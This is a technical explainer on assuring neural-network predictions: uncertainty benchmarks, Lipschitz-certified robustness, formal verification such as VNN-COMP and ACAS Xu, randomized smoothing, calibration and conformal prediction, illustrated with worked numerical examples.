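Wizgall and colleagues also compared their direct scores with the usual detection test. They trained each method on 11 chemical measurements of white wines, again with artificial outputs, then computed its epistemic uncertainty for other white wines and for red wines, which were the unfamiliar inputs. The scores work as in the image tests, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

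| Method | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The Gaussian process does very well on all wines, but so does Bayesian linear regression, which can only fit a straight-line relationship. Neither beats the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores the outputs. Red wines lie so far from white ones that any measure of uncertainty that grows with distance will detect them.

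For the last column, the team selected about 134 wines of each colour so that the reds were no further from the centre of the training data than the whites. The reds still had unusual combinations of values, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The deep ensemble now does best, because its members disagree more about these combinations.

A higher detection score doesn't mean a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty. When the true function came from a Gaussian process, the team could calculate the exact variance of the plausible functions, which was typically 1.36 times as high for the matched reds as for the matched whites. Used as a detector, this variance scored only 0.643, almost the same as the ensemble's 0.645 on those tasks. A detector with a perfect estimate of the variance would be right not to flag many of the red wines, because they are no harder to predict than the whites.

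From the whites to the matched reds, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate rose by a factor of 1.49 and the plain Gaussian process's by a factor of 1.27, so both reflected the change. VLGP's estimate rose by a factor of only 1.05, and SNGP's fell to 0.85 times its value on the whites. Once the effect of distance was removed, however, the Gaussian process's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true variance, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble's.

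Distance from the centre of the data can be a misleading measure of novelty. If half the training landings took place in 1 millimetre of water and half in 5, a depth of 3 is at the centre but 2 millimetres from any of them. Measuring distance to the nearest examples fixes this case, but the average distance to the ten nearest training wines scored only 0.567 on the matched wines. A system that hands over control when distance-based uncertainty is high should catch inputs well outside the data, but it may miss new combinations of familiar values. The wine test is one example with few matched wines, so it can't show how often such misses happen.

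### Fifty opinions about one picture

Paplhám and colleagues avoid artificial outputs by using images that many people have labelled. In one collection, about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 photographs. They treat the share of votes for each class as its true probability. The model's *regret* is its expected loss minus the lowest possible expected loss.

Suppose 40 people see a cat and 10 see a dog, and the model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Its expected log loss is 0.64. The best possible prediction, 0.8 and 0.2, has an expected loss of 0.50, so the regret is 0.14. With a single label, the engineer would see a loss of either 0.05 or 3.00 and could not work out the regret from either.

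The team tested 14 methods, including ensembles, dropout and SNGP, by how well their epistemic estimates identified images with high regret. It then compared the methods' ranking on this test with their ranking at detecting unfamiliar images. The rank correlation was 0.18 for images similar to the training classes and 0.04 for very different ones. On photographs with many guesses of each person's age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. In the wine test, the correlation between the detection ranking and the main benchmark was 0.78 for all wines and 0.28 for the matched ones. Methods that are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore sometimes give good epistemic estimates, but not reliably enough for an engineer to assume it.

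How well a method chooses examples to label is also a doubtful test of its uncertainty estimates. Across several collections with one label per training image, Paplhám and colleagues found that labeling the images with the highest true regret typically gave a result 4 percent worse than random selection. A label is useful if it improves predictions for many other images, and the label of an unusual image can fail to do that even when the image has high regret. The ship propulsion test is therefore better evidence that Gaussian processes choose useful data than that their error bars are right.

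Human votes measure the true uncertainty imperfectly, since 50 people can make the same mistake about a blurred picture. They can still be used to check the claim by Mucsányi and colleagues that no existing method gives separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Part of their evidence was that the two estimates often rise and fall together. But on the 10,000 photographs, the true values of the two uncertainties also had a rank correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates should be strongly correlated.

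An engineer who wants to pass doubtful cases to a human may not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The best rule for reducing errors among the accepted cases is to reject the cases with the highest total uncertainty, the sum of the two. When Hofman and colleagues tested this on images in 1,000 classes, a single unmodified network was highly competitive. Some ensemble-based methods did better, while the evidential networks consistently did worse.

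## How is the continuity of a deep network certified?

Even a good uncertainty score does not limit how much a prediction can change when the input changes slightly. A certificate like the one in the runway example needs a small proven limit, and the limit obtained by multiplying the layer norms of an ordinary deep network is usually far too large. Engineers can instead build a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant, analyse a network after training, or run the network on many noisy copies of the input and take the most common prediction.

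### From a lead in scores to a safe radius

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, with ordinary Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores. If the two highest scores at an input are a and b, the decision can't change within

radius = (a − b) / (√2 × L)

This is the margin theorem, and its proof is short. For the decision to change, another score must at least equal the highest one. The smallest change that closes a gap g between them lowers the top score by g/2 and raises the other by g/2, which moves the list of scores a distance of g/√2. When the input moves a distance r, the scores move by at most L × r, so the decision cannot change as long as L × r is below g/√2.

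If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and its top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the gap is 1.4 and the certified radius is 0.99. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes only one run of the network.

A large gap doesn't certify a radius unless the constant L is known. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the gap ten times larger, but L grows by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plotted the gap around one small photograph for two networks. In a standard 56-layer network, the gap was 10.2 at the photograph but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

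### Layers that can't stretch

If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The simplest way to ensure this is spectral normalization with a limit of 1, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. The normalized matrix doesn't stretch any direction, but it may shrink some a lot. If a matrix scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the factors after normalization are 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers shrink the second direction, and any gap in scores that depends on it, to about a millionth of its original size.

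An *orthogonal* matrix avoids this loss because it keeps every length unchanged, as a rotation does. An ordinary training step would make the matrix no longer orthogonal. One solution is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights, where exp(A) is the sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on. For a layer with two inputs, the result is always a rotation, and training only sets the angle. Luo and colleagues describe the Cayley transform, an alternative that replaces the infinite sum with a matrix inverse but can't produce some orthogonal matrices, such as a rotation by exactly 180 degrees. In a fully connected layer, the engineer can compute the final weights once and store them, so predictions take no more computation than in an ordinary network.

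*Convex-potential* layers build the activation function into the constraint:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer is x − 2 ReLU(x), or −|x|, whose slope is 1 below zero and −1 above it. With more inputs, as long as the same neurons stay active, the subtracted term scales each of several perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and 2, so the whole layer scales each by a factor between −1 and 1.

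ReLU on its own can also reduce a list's Euclidean length, as when it turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). Many constrained networks instead use a sorting activation, which puts the larger number of each pair first. It turns (−2, 3) into (3, −2), and the length always stays the same. Anil and colleagues proved that suitably constrained networks with sorting can approximate any single-output function with a given Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues caution that this result doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance, because distance in the proof is the largest change in any one number.

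These layers bound the network's Lipschitz constant, but they don't ensure a useful gap between the top two class scores. A network that gives every class nearly the same score can also have a constant of at most 1, but its certified radii are close to zero. Training therefore has to widen the gap. One common method subtracts √2 × ε from the correct class's score during training, where ε is the radius the engineer wants. The correct class then has to lead by at least that amount to count as the top score in the training loss.

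### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest constrained networks, with up to two billion parameters. Each training step moves the weights from one orthogonal matrix to another. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its features by one position, which can't change their length. The table gives results for their largest models.

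| Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separate models, each trained for a different radius. The model trained for the larger radius has an ordinary accuracy 16 percentage points lower than the other. Unconstrained networks classify well over 80 percent of ImageNet correctly, so even the model for the small radius is much less accurate than they are.

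Designers can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 tests without artificially generated training images, an older design called AOL reached 49.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, compared with 43.3 percent for LipNeXt's 256-million-parameter model. But AOL's ordinary accuracy was 71.6 percent, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0 percent. More training data improves both kinds of accuracy, and the CIFAR results in the table used generated images as extra data. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

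### When the certifying software is wrong

The margin theorem assumes that L is at least as large as the true constant. A standard algorithm for the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a number that is too small. If each of ten layers has a norm of 1.1 but the algorithm returns 1.0, the true product is 2.6 instead of 1.0, and the guaranteed radius in the example falls from 0.99 to 0.38.

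Such errors have occurred in real software. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for one certification method. Brau and colleagues report a demonstration in which the code certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although too many images had adversarial examples within that distance for all the certificates to be correct.

LipNeXt's constant of 1 is also approximate in practice. Its training cuts off the infinite sum after a few terms and uses low-precision numbers, so the matrices drift from exact orthogonality. The software corrects them once per pass through the data, but an assurance case would still need to bound the drift that remains in the deployed network.

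### A tighter constant for a finished network

An engineer assessing somebody else's network can't choose its layers. For this case, Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP in 2019, which often gives a much smaller bound than the product of the norms. It uses the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by u, its output changes by some h between 0 and u, so h(u − h) is never negative.

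Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1)

Both weight matrices have a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. Now let x change by u. The neurons' outputs change by h₁ and h₂, and the network's output changes by h₁ − h₂. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

u² − (h₁ − h₂)² = 2h₁(u − h₁) + 2h₂(u − h₂) + (u − h₁ − h₂)²

Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. The constant is therefore at most 1, which is half the product bound. It is exactly 1 because y falls from 0 to −1 as x rises from −1 to 0.

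For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers (both 2 in this example) that give the smallest constant this method can prove. The search is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation problem with reliable solution methods. However, its matrix has a row for every neuron, so the computation needed rises steeply with the size of the network. Later methods split the problem by layers to handle deeper networks. The result is still an upper bound, because the proof allows combinations of slopes that may not occur for any input.

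### Proving a requirement for a region of inputs

A single constant for all inputs can also be larger than necessary for the few that matter. *Bound propagation* instead bounds the outputs the network can produce from a limited region of inputs. In the same small network, suppose x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the output y must stay above −1.2. The first neuron's output then lies between 0 and 0.5, and the second's between 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a range for y of −1.5 to 0, which doesn't prove that y stays above −1.2.

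The ranges are too wide because calculating them ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. *Linear* bound propagation accounts for this by enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines. The second neuron is always on in this region, so its output is exactly x + 1. The first neuron's output is at least x, because ReLU never returns less than its input. So y is at least x − (x + 1) = −1, and the requirement holds.

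In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up. If the bounds are too loose, the software can pick a neuron that might be on or off and treat the two cases separately, with tighter lines in each. This procedure, called *branch and bound*, keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the requirement.

A verifier is *sound* if every requirement it reports as proved holds. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete, and splitting makes them complete for ReLU networks.

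Complete verification is *NP-complete* for these networks. It is NP-hard, like finding the exact Lipschitz constant, but anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. The annual verification competition includes networks that encode NP-complete logic puzzles. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe networks in which each input represents a statement that is true or false. Some combination of input values produces the target output exactly when all the puzzle's conditions can be true together.

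### Collision avoidance, case by case

The best-known test for verifiers is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

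Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for these networks in 2017. One of them covers another aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft. In every such situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Testing can't establish this, because the network could still give the wrong advice between the points tested. Even a grid with 1,000 values for each of the five inputs has 10¹⁵ points, which would take about 32 years to test at a million runs per second. A verifier instead calculates bounds on the difference between scores for the whole region. If the bounds are too loose, it considers the on and off cases of individual neurons separately, or splits the input ranges into smaller ones, which is practical because there are so few inputs.

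The competition checks four of the requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, giving 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that in the original work, some of these checks took seconds, some took days and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem.

These proofs establish more than stability, because a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be stable but would fail the requirement for an approaching aircraft. The competition's new specification language can also compare two runs of the same network, so an engineer could require that more water on the runway never shortens the predicted landing distance. Such proofs are possible when people can describe the dangerous situations as ranges of distance, angle or depth, but nobody knows how to write "there is a pedestrian in this image" as a condition on pixel values.

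### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a two-person team wrote in two months with an AI coding tool.

A verifier may itself contain bugs, so the competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparable check for a proof, so in most cases a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some test problems have answers known in advance, which helps to catch unsound tools.

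The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier with 18 requirements, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean the tools can prove much about it.

Kaulen measured how long complete verification takes for six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer, and those runs took about 35 days of computing in total.

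These unanswered cases can make networks hard to compare. With each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent, with no answer for 6.6 percent of images. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, with no answer for 14.3 percent. If every unanswered image were safe, the wider network would be ahead, with 74.6 percent against 72.6 percent.

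When Kaulen allowed changes of up to 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.5 percent. Brau and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, the best network trained to resist known attacks classifies 74 percent of images correctly under attack. That network may well be more robust, but resisting known attacks doesn't prove that no other attack would succeed.

### A vote over noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* doesn't require any analysis of the network's weights. It has three steps:

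1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count how often it chooses each class.
3. Return the class with the most votes, and calculate a radius from the vote shares.

Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it, so that z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If the two leading classes would get shares p₁ and p₂ of infinitely many votes, the decision can't change within

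radius = (σ/2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The formula works because moving the input by r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and z(p₁) falls by r/σ. As Brau and colleagues explain, z(p) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network, so averaging over the noise smooths even a network whose decisions jump everywhere.

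The certificate applies to this averaged classifier, not to the original network. Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, so the software estimates them. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the leading class, its true share is at least about 0.87 with 99.9 percent confidence, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. With σ = 0.5 and the same confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000.

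Hu and colleagues object that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, so most studies test 1,000 images or fewer. At 10,000 runs per image, a camera that takes 30 images per second would require 300,000 runs every second. They also object that some certificates, typically fewer than 0.1 percent, may be false, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical.

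The second objection is weaker than it looks. For a unanimous vote, going from one false certificate in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. The number of runs needed even for the one-in-a-thousand guarantee is a more serious obstacle.

Smoothing has nevertheless produced much higher certified accuracy on large images than constrained networks. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues certified 71 percent of the ImageNet images they tested at a radius of 0.5, using an image-generation model to remove the noise before classification. LipNeXt certified 41.2 percent at the smaller radius of 0.14. The two systems used different networks and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method.

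### Transformers

Smoothing can also certify transformers. The margin theorem can't be applied to them directly because standard self-attention has no single Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Some researchers have replaced the dot products in self-attention with squared distances, but the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows other design ideas from transformers but leaves out attention.

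Verifiers can handle attention within a small region, where its rate of change is limited. The competition includes two image transformers, but they have only two and three layers and classify about 60 and 62 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiers must prove that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range.

### Do the certified changes matter in use?

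A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.14 allows one of these values to change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all of them to change by about two thirds of a step. Neither change is much like the effect of rain on a lens or a slight turn of the camera. Shifting the striped image by one pixel moved it a distance of 100, although a person would hardly notice it.

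A larger certified radius isn't always better. Removing the distant pedestrian changed the image by at most 5, so a network that detects the pedestrian with a certified radius of 5 will still report one after the removal. A certified radius of 5 around the image of the empty road would be worse, because the network would always miss a pedestrian who appeared in that patch.

Engineers can describe the relevant changes more directly. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements in a room, but the example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far smaller than the vibration of any vehicle. In another set, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on all the versions it can generate within a given range. The proof is useful only if these images include the distortions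 that occur in practice. For text, researchers have certified networks against a given number of changed characters instead of a distance, but changing a single character can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Stable and wrong

Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong for all nearby inputs. Certified accuracy does count correctness, but only on test images with known labels. Once the system is in use, each new input gets a certified radius but has no label to check the prediction against.

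The certified radius is also a poor warning of unfamiliar inputs, because it can be largest where training data is most sparse. In the earlier example of a classifier with scores 2t and t at a distance t from the data, the Lipschitz constant is √5 along that line. If the constant is √5 everywhere, the certified radius is t/3.16, which grows from 0.3 at t = 1 to 3.2 at t = 10.

### The same limit from a kernel

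A Gaussian process provides a similar certificate without any special layers or search. In the two-point example, the posterior mean can change by at most 1.06 per unit of input. Suppose a system acts whenever the mean exceeds 0.5. The mean at x = 0 is 0.99, so the system must also act at every input within 0.49/1.06, or about 0.46, of x = 0. The mean actually stays above 0.5 from x = −1.13 to about x = 2, so this certificate is also pessimistic.

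A squared-exponential kernel also rules out kinks in the mean and limits how fast the error bars can change. A network with ReLU or sorting activations has kinks, and its Lipschitz constant sets no limit on error bars. But an engineer can fix a constrained network's Lipschitz constant before seeing any data, while the Gaussian process's limit depends on the measurements.

For images, the plain kernel uses the same pixel distance as the certificates for networks. Deep kernel learning replaces the pixels with a network's features, but the limit on the mean must then be multiplied by that network's Lipschitz constant. A proven limit of 1.06 stays at 1.06 if the features come from orthogonal layers and sorting, but rises to about 20,000 if they come from a network like Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer example, which has a layer product of 19,248.

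## How can calibration and coverage be guaranteed?

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still predict a 10 percent chance that a landing will run long when the true chance is 18 percent. Testing its probabilities requires observed outcomes, usually from held-out cases (examples not used in training). An engineer can use these cases to correct the probabilities or to put an interval with proven coverage around each prediction.

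### Measuring and correcting confidence

Suppose a classifier predicts, for each of 100 held-out landings, whether the aircraft will stop within 7,000 feet. If its scores for the two outcomes differ by g, its confidence in the higher-scoring outcome is 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

| Gap between scores | Landings | Correct | Confidence | Confidence with scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 98.2% | 88.1% |
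| 2 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 73.1% | 62.2% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises such a table in one number. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 10.2 + 0.3 × 14.7 + 0.2 × 13.1, or 12.1 percentage points.

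*Temperature scaling* divides every score by the same positive number T. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found this correction very effective for image classifiers. The usual choice is the T that gives the held-out outcomes the highest probability, which is about 2.0 in this example. The ECE then falls to 0.6 points, but this estimate is optimistic because it uses the same landings that determined T. A fair test needs new landings. Scaling doesn't change which class has the higher score, so the classifier is still right for 78 of the 100 landings.

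With two classes, temperature scaling uses one number to move every confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct a classifier that is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another. More flexible corrections can, but they need more data. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compared temperature scaling with two more flexible corrections on radar images taken from different angles in training and testing. Temperature scaling worked best at every training set size, while the other two helped little or made calibration worse.

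### Bins can hide errors or invent them

Each bin in the table contains only one confidence value. In practice, the values within a bin differ, and their errors can cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have 82 percent confidence and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half have 88 percent confidence and are right 80 percent of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85 percent, so the measured calibration error is zero, although every confidence value in the bin is wrong by 8 points.

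Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that an exact binned calibration error never exceeds the true error but can be far below it. In an extreme case, all the scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and the event always happens at half of those scores and never at the other half. A single bin would show no error, yet every score is wrong by at least 0.49. For a real network that classified ImageNet photographs, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

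Finer bins contain fewer cases each, so their observed frequencies are noisier. If 1,000 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model are sorted into 100 bins of ten, and the true probabilities are near one half, the observed frequency in a bin will typically differ from the true one by 16 percentage points through chance alone. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting. If a bin contains m cases and the event happened in a share y of them, the correction subtracts y(1 − y)/(m − 1) from the squared error in that bin. The number of cases needed for a good estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of linearly.

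No finite set of bins can measure the error of a model whose output can be any number between 0 and 1, unless the engineer assumes that the true frequency changes smoothly with the score. Kumar and colleagues therefore restrict the model to B different outputs:

1. Fit a smooth correction, similar to temperature scaling, on one part of the held-out data.
2. Use another part to choose B bins that contain equal numbers of predictions.
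3. Replace every corrected score in a bin with the average corrected score there.

An older method outputs the share of events in each bin. Those shares vary more by chance than the corrected scores do, so the older method needs more data. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, it needs on the order of B/ε² cases, while the new method needs on the order of B + 1/ε². With 100 bins and an ε of 0.02, the older method needs 250,000 cases and the new one 2,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 cases for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the new method's calibration error was 35 percent lower than the older method's.

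The theorem behind these figures contains an unspecified constant, so it can't provide a sample size for an assurance case. But if a model has only a few possible output values, an engineer can check each one like any other proportion. Suppose the model outputs 2 percent for 1,000 fresh, randomly chosen landings, and 20 of them run long. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate for landings with that output lies between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. If the model has ten possible values, using 99.5 percent confidence for each gives at least 95 percent confidence in all ten intervals together.

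### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* guarantees coverage instead of calibration. It turns the predictions of any model into intervals or sets that contain the outcome with a chosen probability. The split version has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. For each of n other cases, the calibration cases, compute a score that measures how badly the prediction fits the outcome. For landing distances, this can be the size of the error in feet.
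3. Choose an error rate α. Round (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number k, and let q be the kth smallest score.
4. For a new input, include every possible outcome whose score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration landings and an error rate of 10 percent, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 340 feet and the model predicts 6,100 feet for a new landing, the interval runs from 5,760 to 6,440 feet.

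The theorem requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The interval then contains the new case's outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any distribution of outcomes.

The proof uses only the rank of the new landing's error, which is still unknown, when it is pooled with the 99 calibration errors. By exchangeability, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. If it is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller than the new error, so the new error can't exceed the 90th smallest calibration error, and the interval contains the outcome. The probability of this is 90 in 100, and ties between errors can only raise it.

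A poor model has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but its coverage is just as good. In this simple form, the interval is also as wide in 1 millimetre of water as in 6. Dividing each error by the model's own standard deviation before ranking makes the intervals wider where the model is less certain. A better uncertainty estimate then produces more useful intervals, but the coverage guarantee holds even with a poor one.

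### What a rare failure costs

If k is larger than n, there is no kth smallest score, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval therefore requires an error rate of at least 1/(n + 1). *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) notes that some papers overlook this minimum and allow any error rate above zero.

For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. With exactly 99,999, q is the largest error among them, so a single outlier, such as a landing with a burst tyre, could determine the width of every interval.

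A Gaussian process can give an interval for the same error rate from two measurements. In the two-point example, the predictive distribution at x = 1 has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.61. A Gaussian variable has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling more than 4.4 standard deviations from its mean, so the interval is 0.79 ± 2.7. The data contain no information about events that rare, so the interval depends on assuming that the tails are Gaussian, which conformal prediction does not require.

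### Coverage on average

The 90 percent coverage in the theorem is an average over both calibration samples and new cases. If the 99 landings in a calibration sample happen to have small errors, the intervals will be too narrow for every later flight. For continuous errors, actual coverage falls below 85 percent for about 6 percent of samples of this size. To be 95 percent confident that the intervals in use cover at least 90 percent of outcomes, an engineer can take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the same confidence requires about 300,000 calibration cases.

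Averaging over inputs is harder to correct, because good overall coverage can hide a group whose intervals are always wrong, like the deep-water landings in the runway example. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for a drug's effect are wrong for every patient under 25.

Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input for all distributions. Suppose a method did, and consider its interval at a depth of exactly 2 millimetres. Landing distances might follow a completely different pattern in a band of depths around 2 so narrow that the data almost certainly include no landing from it. The method would receive the same data with or without this pattern, so it would output the same interval. To be right in both cases, the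 interval must allow for any distance. The same argument works at every depth whose exact value has zero probability, so the expected width of the intervals is infinite at almost all of these depths.

A more modest aim is coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. An engineer can get this by running the ordinary method with an error rate of αδ. For 95 percent coverage in every group of at least a tenth of the patients, the overall coverage must be 99.5 percent, which usually makes the intervals very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the groups can be arbitrary. If the engineer names a few groups in advance, such as grooved and smooth runways, calibrating each group separately gives coverage within it.

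The impossibility proof relies on distributions that change abruptly. If landing distances vary smoothly with depth, landings at 1.9 and 2.1 millimetres provide evidence about 2.0. Barber and colleagues cite methods whose coverage at each input becomes correct under such smoothness as the data grow. A Gaussian process's kernel is an assumption of this kind. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) adds that similar impossibility results hold for intervals around the average outcome at an input. A Gaussian process's band for the function is such an interval.

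### When conditions change

If engineers calibrate on summer landings and the aircraft flies through winter, the cases aren't exchangeable. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and winter doubles their spread. Intervals that covered 90 percent of summer landings would cover only 59 percent of winter landings. Recalibrated probabilities have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted.

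*Weighted conformal prediction* allows the mix of inputs to change, provided the distribution of outcomes at each input stays the same. It gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration landings were on grooved runways and 10 on smooth ones, matching the airline's traffic at the time, but half of all future landings will be on smooth runways. Each smooth landing then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each grooved one a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

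The weights add up to 100, and a new landing on a smooth runway adds its own weight of 5. The smallest error rate with a finite interval is therefore 5/105, or 4.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for the unweighted method. The engineer also needs to know the weights, and in practice usually has to estimate them. If no calibration landing took place on ice, weighting the data cannot provide evidence about ice.

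*Online conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. After each outcome, the software adjusts the next interval. For an error rate of 10 percent, it might move a setting nine steps towards wider intervals after each miss and one step towards narrower ones after each hit. The setting can stay within a fixed range only if hits are about nine times as common as misses, so the long-run error rate approaches 10 percent.

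The method must learn the outcome after each prediction and be able to output an interval wide enough to contain any outcome. It guarantees coverage only on average over time. A useless method that outputs an infinite interval nine times and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90 percent coverage. In a sudden storm, the software widens its intervals only after the first misses, and a miss could mean an overrun for the crew.

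### Coverage when someone alters the input

A Lipschitz constant can protect coverage when new images are altered by a distance of at most ε without changing what they show. If the conformal score has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the image, the alteration changes the score by at most Lε. Raising the threshold from q to q + Lε therefore keeps the correct class in the prediction set whenever the original threshold would have included it for the unaltered image.

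Massena and colleagues apply this to networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. They turn each class score into a conformal score with a sigmoid, whose steepness the engineer chooses. If the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 2.5 and ε is 0.02, the threshold rises by 0.05, say from 0.80 to 0.85. The extra computation is negligible.

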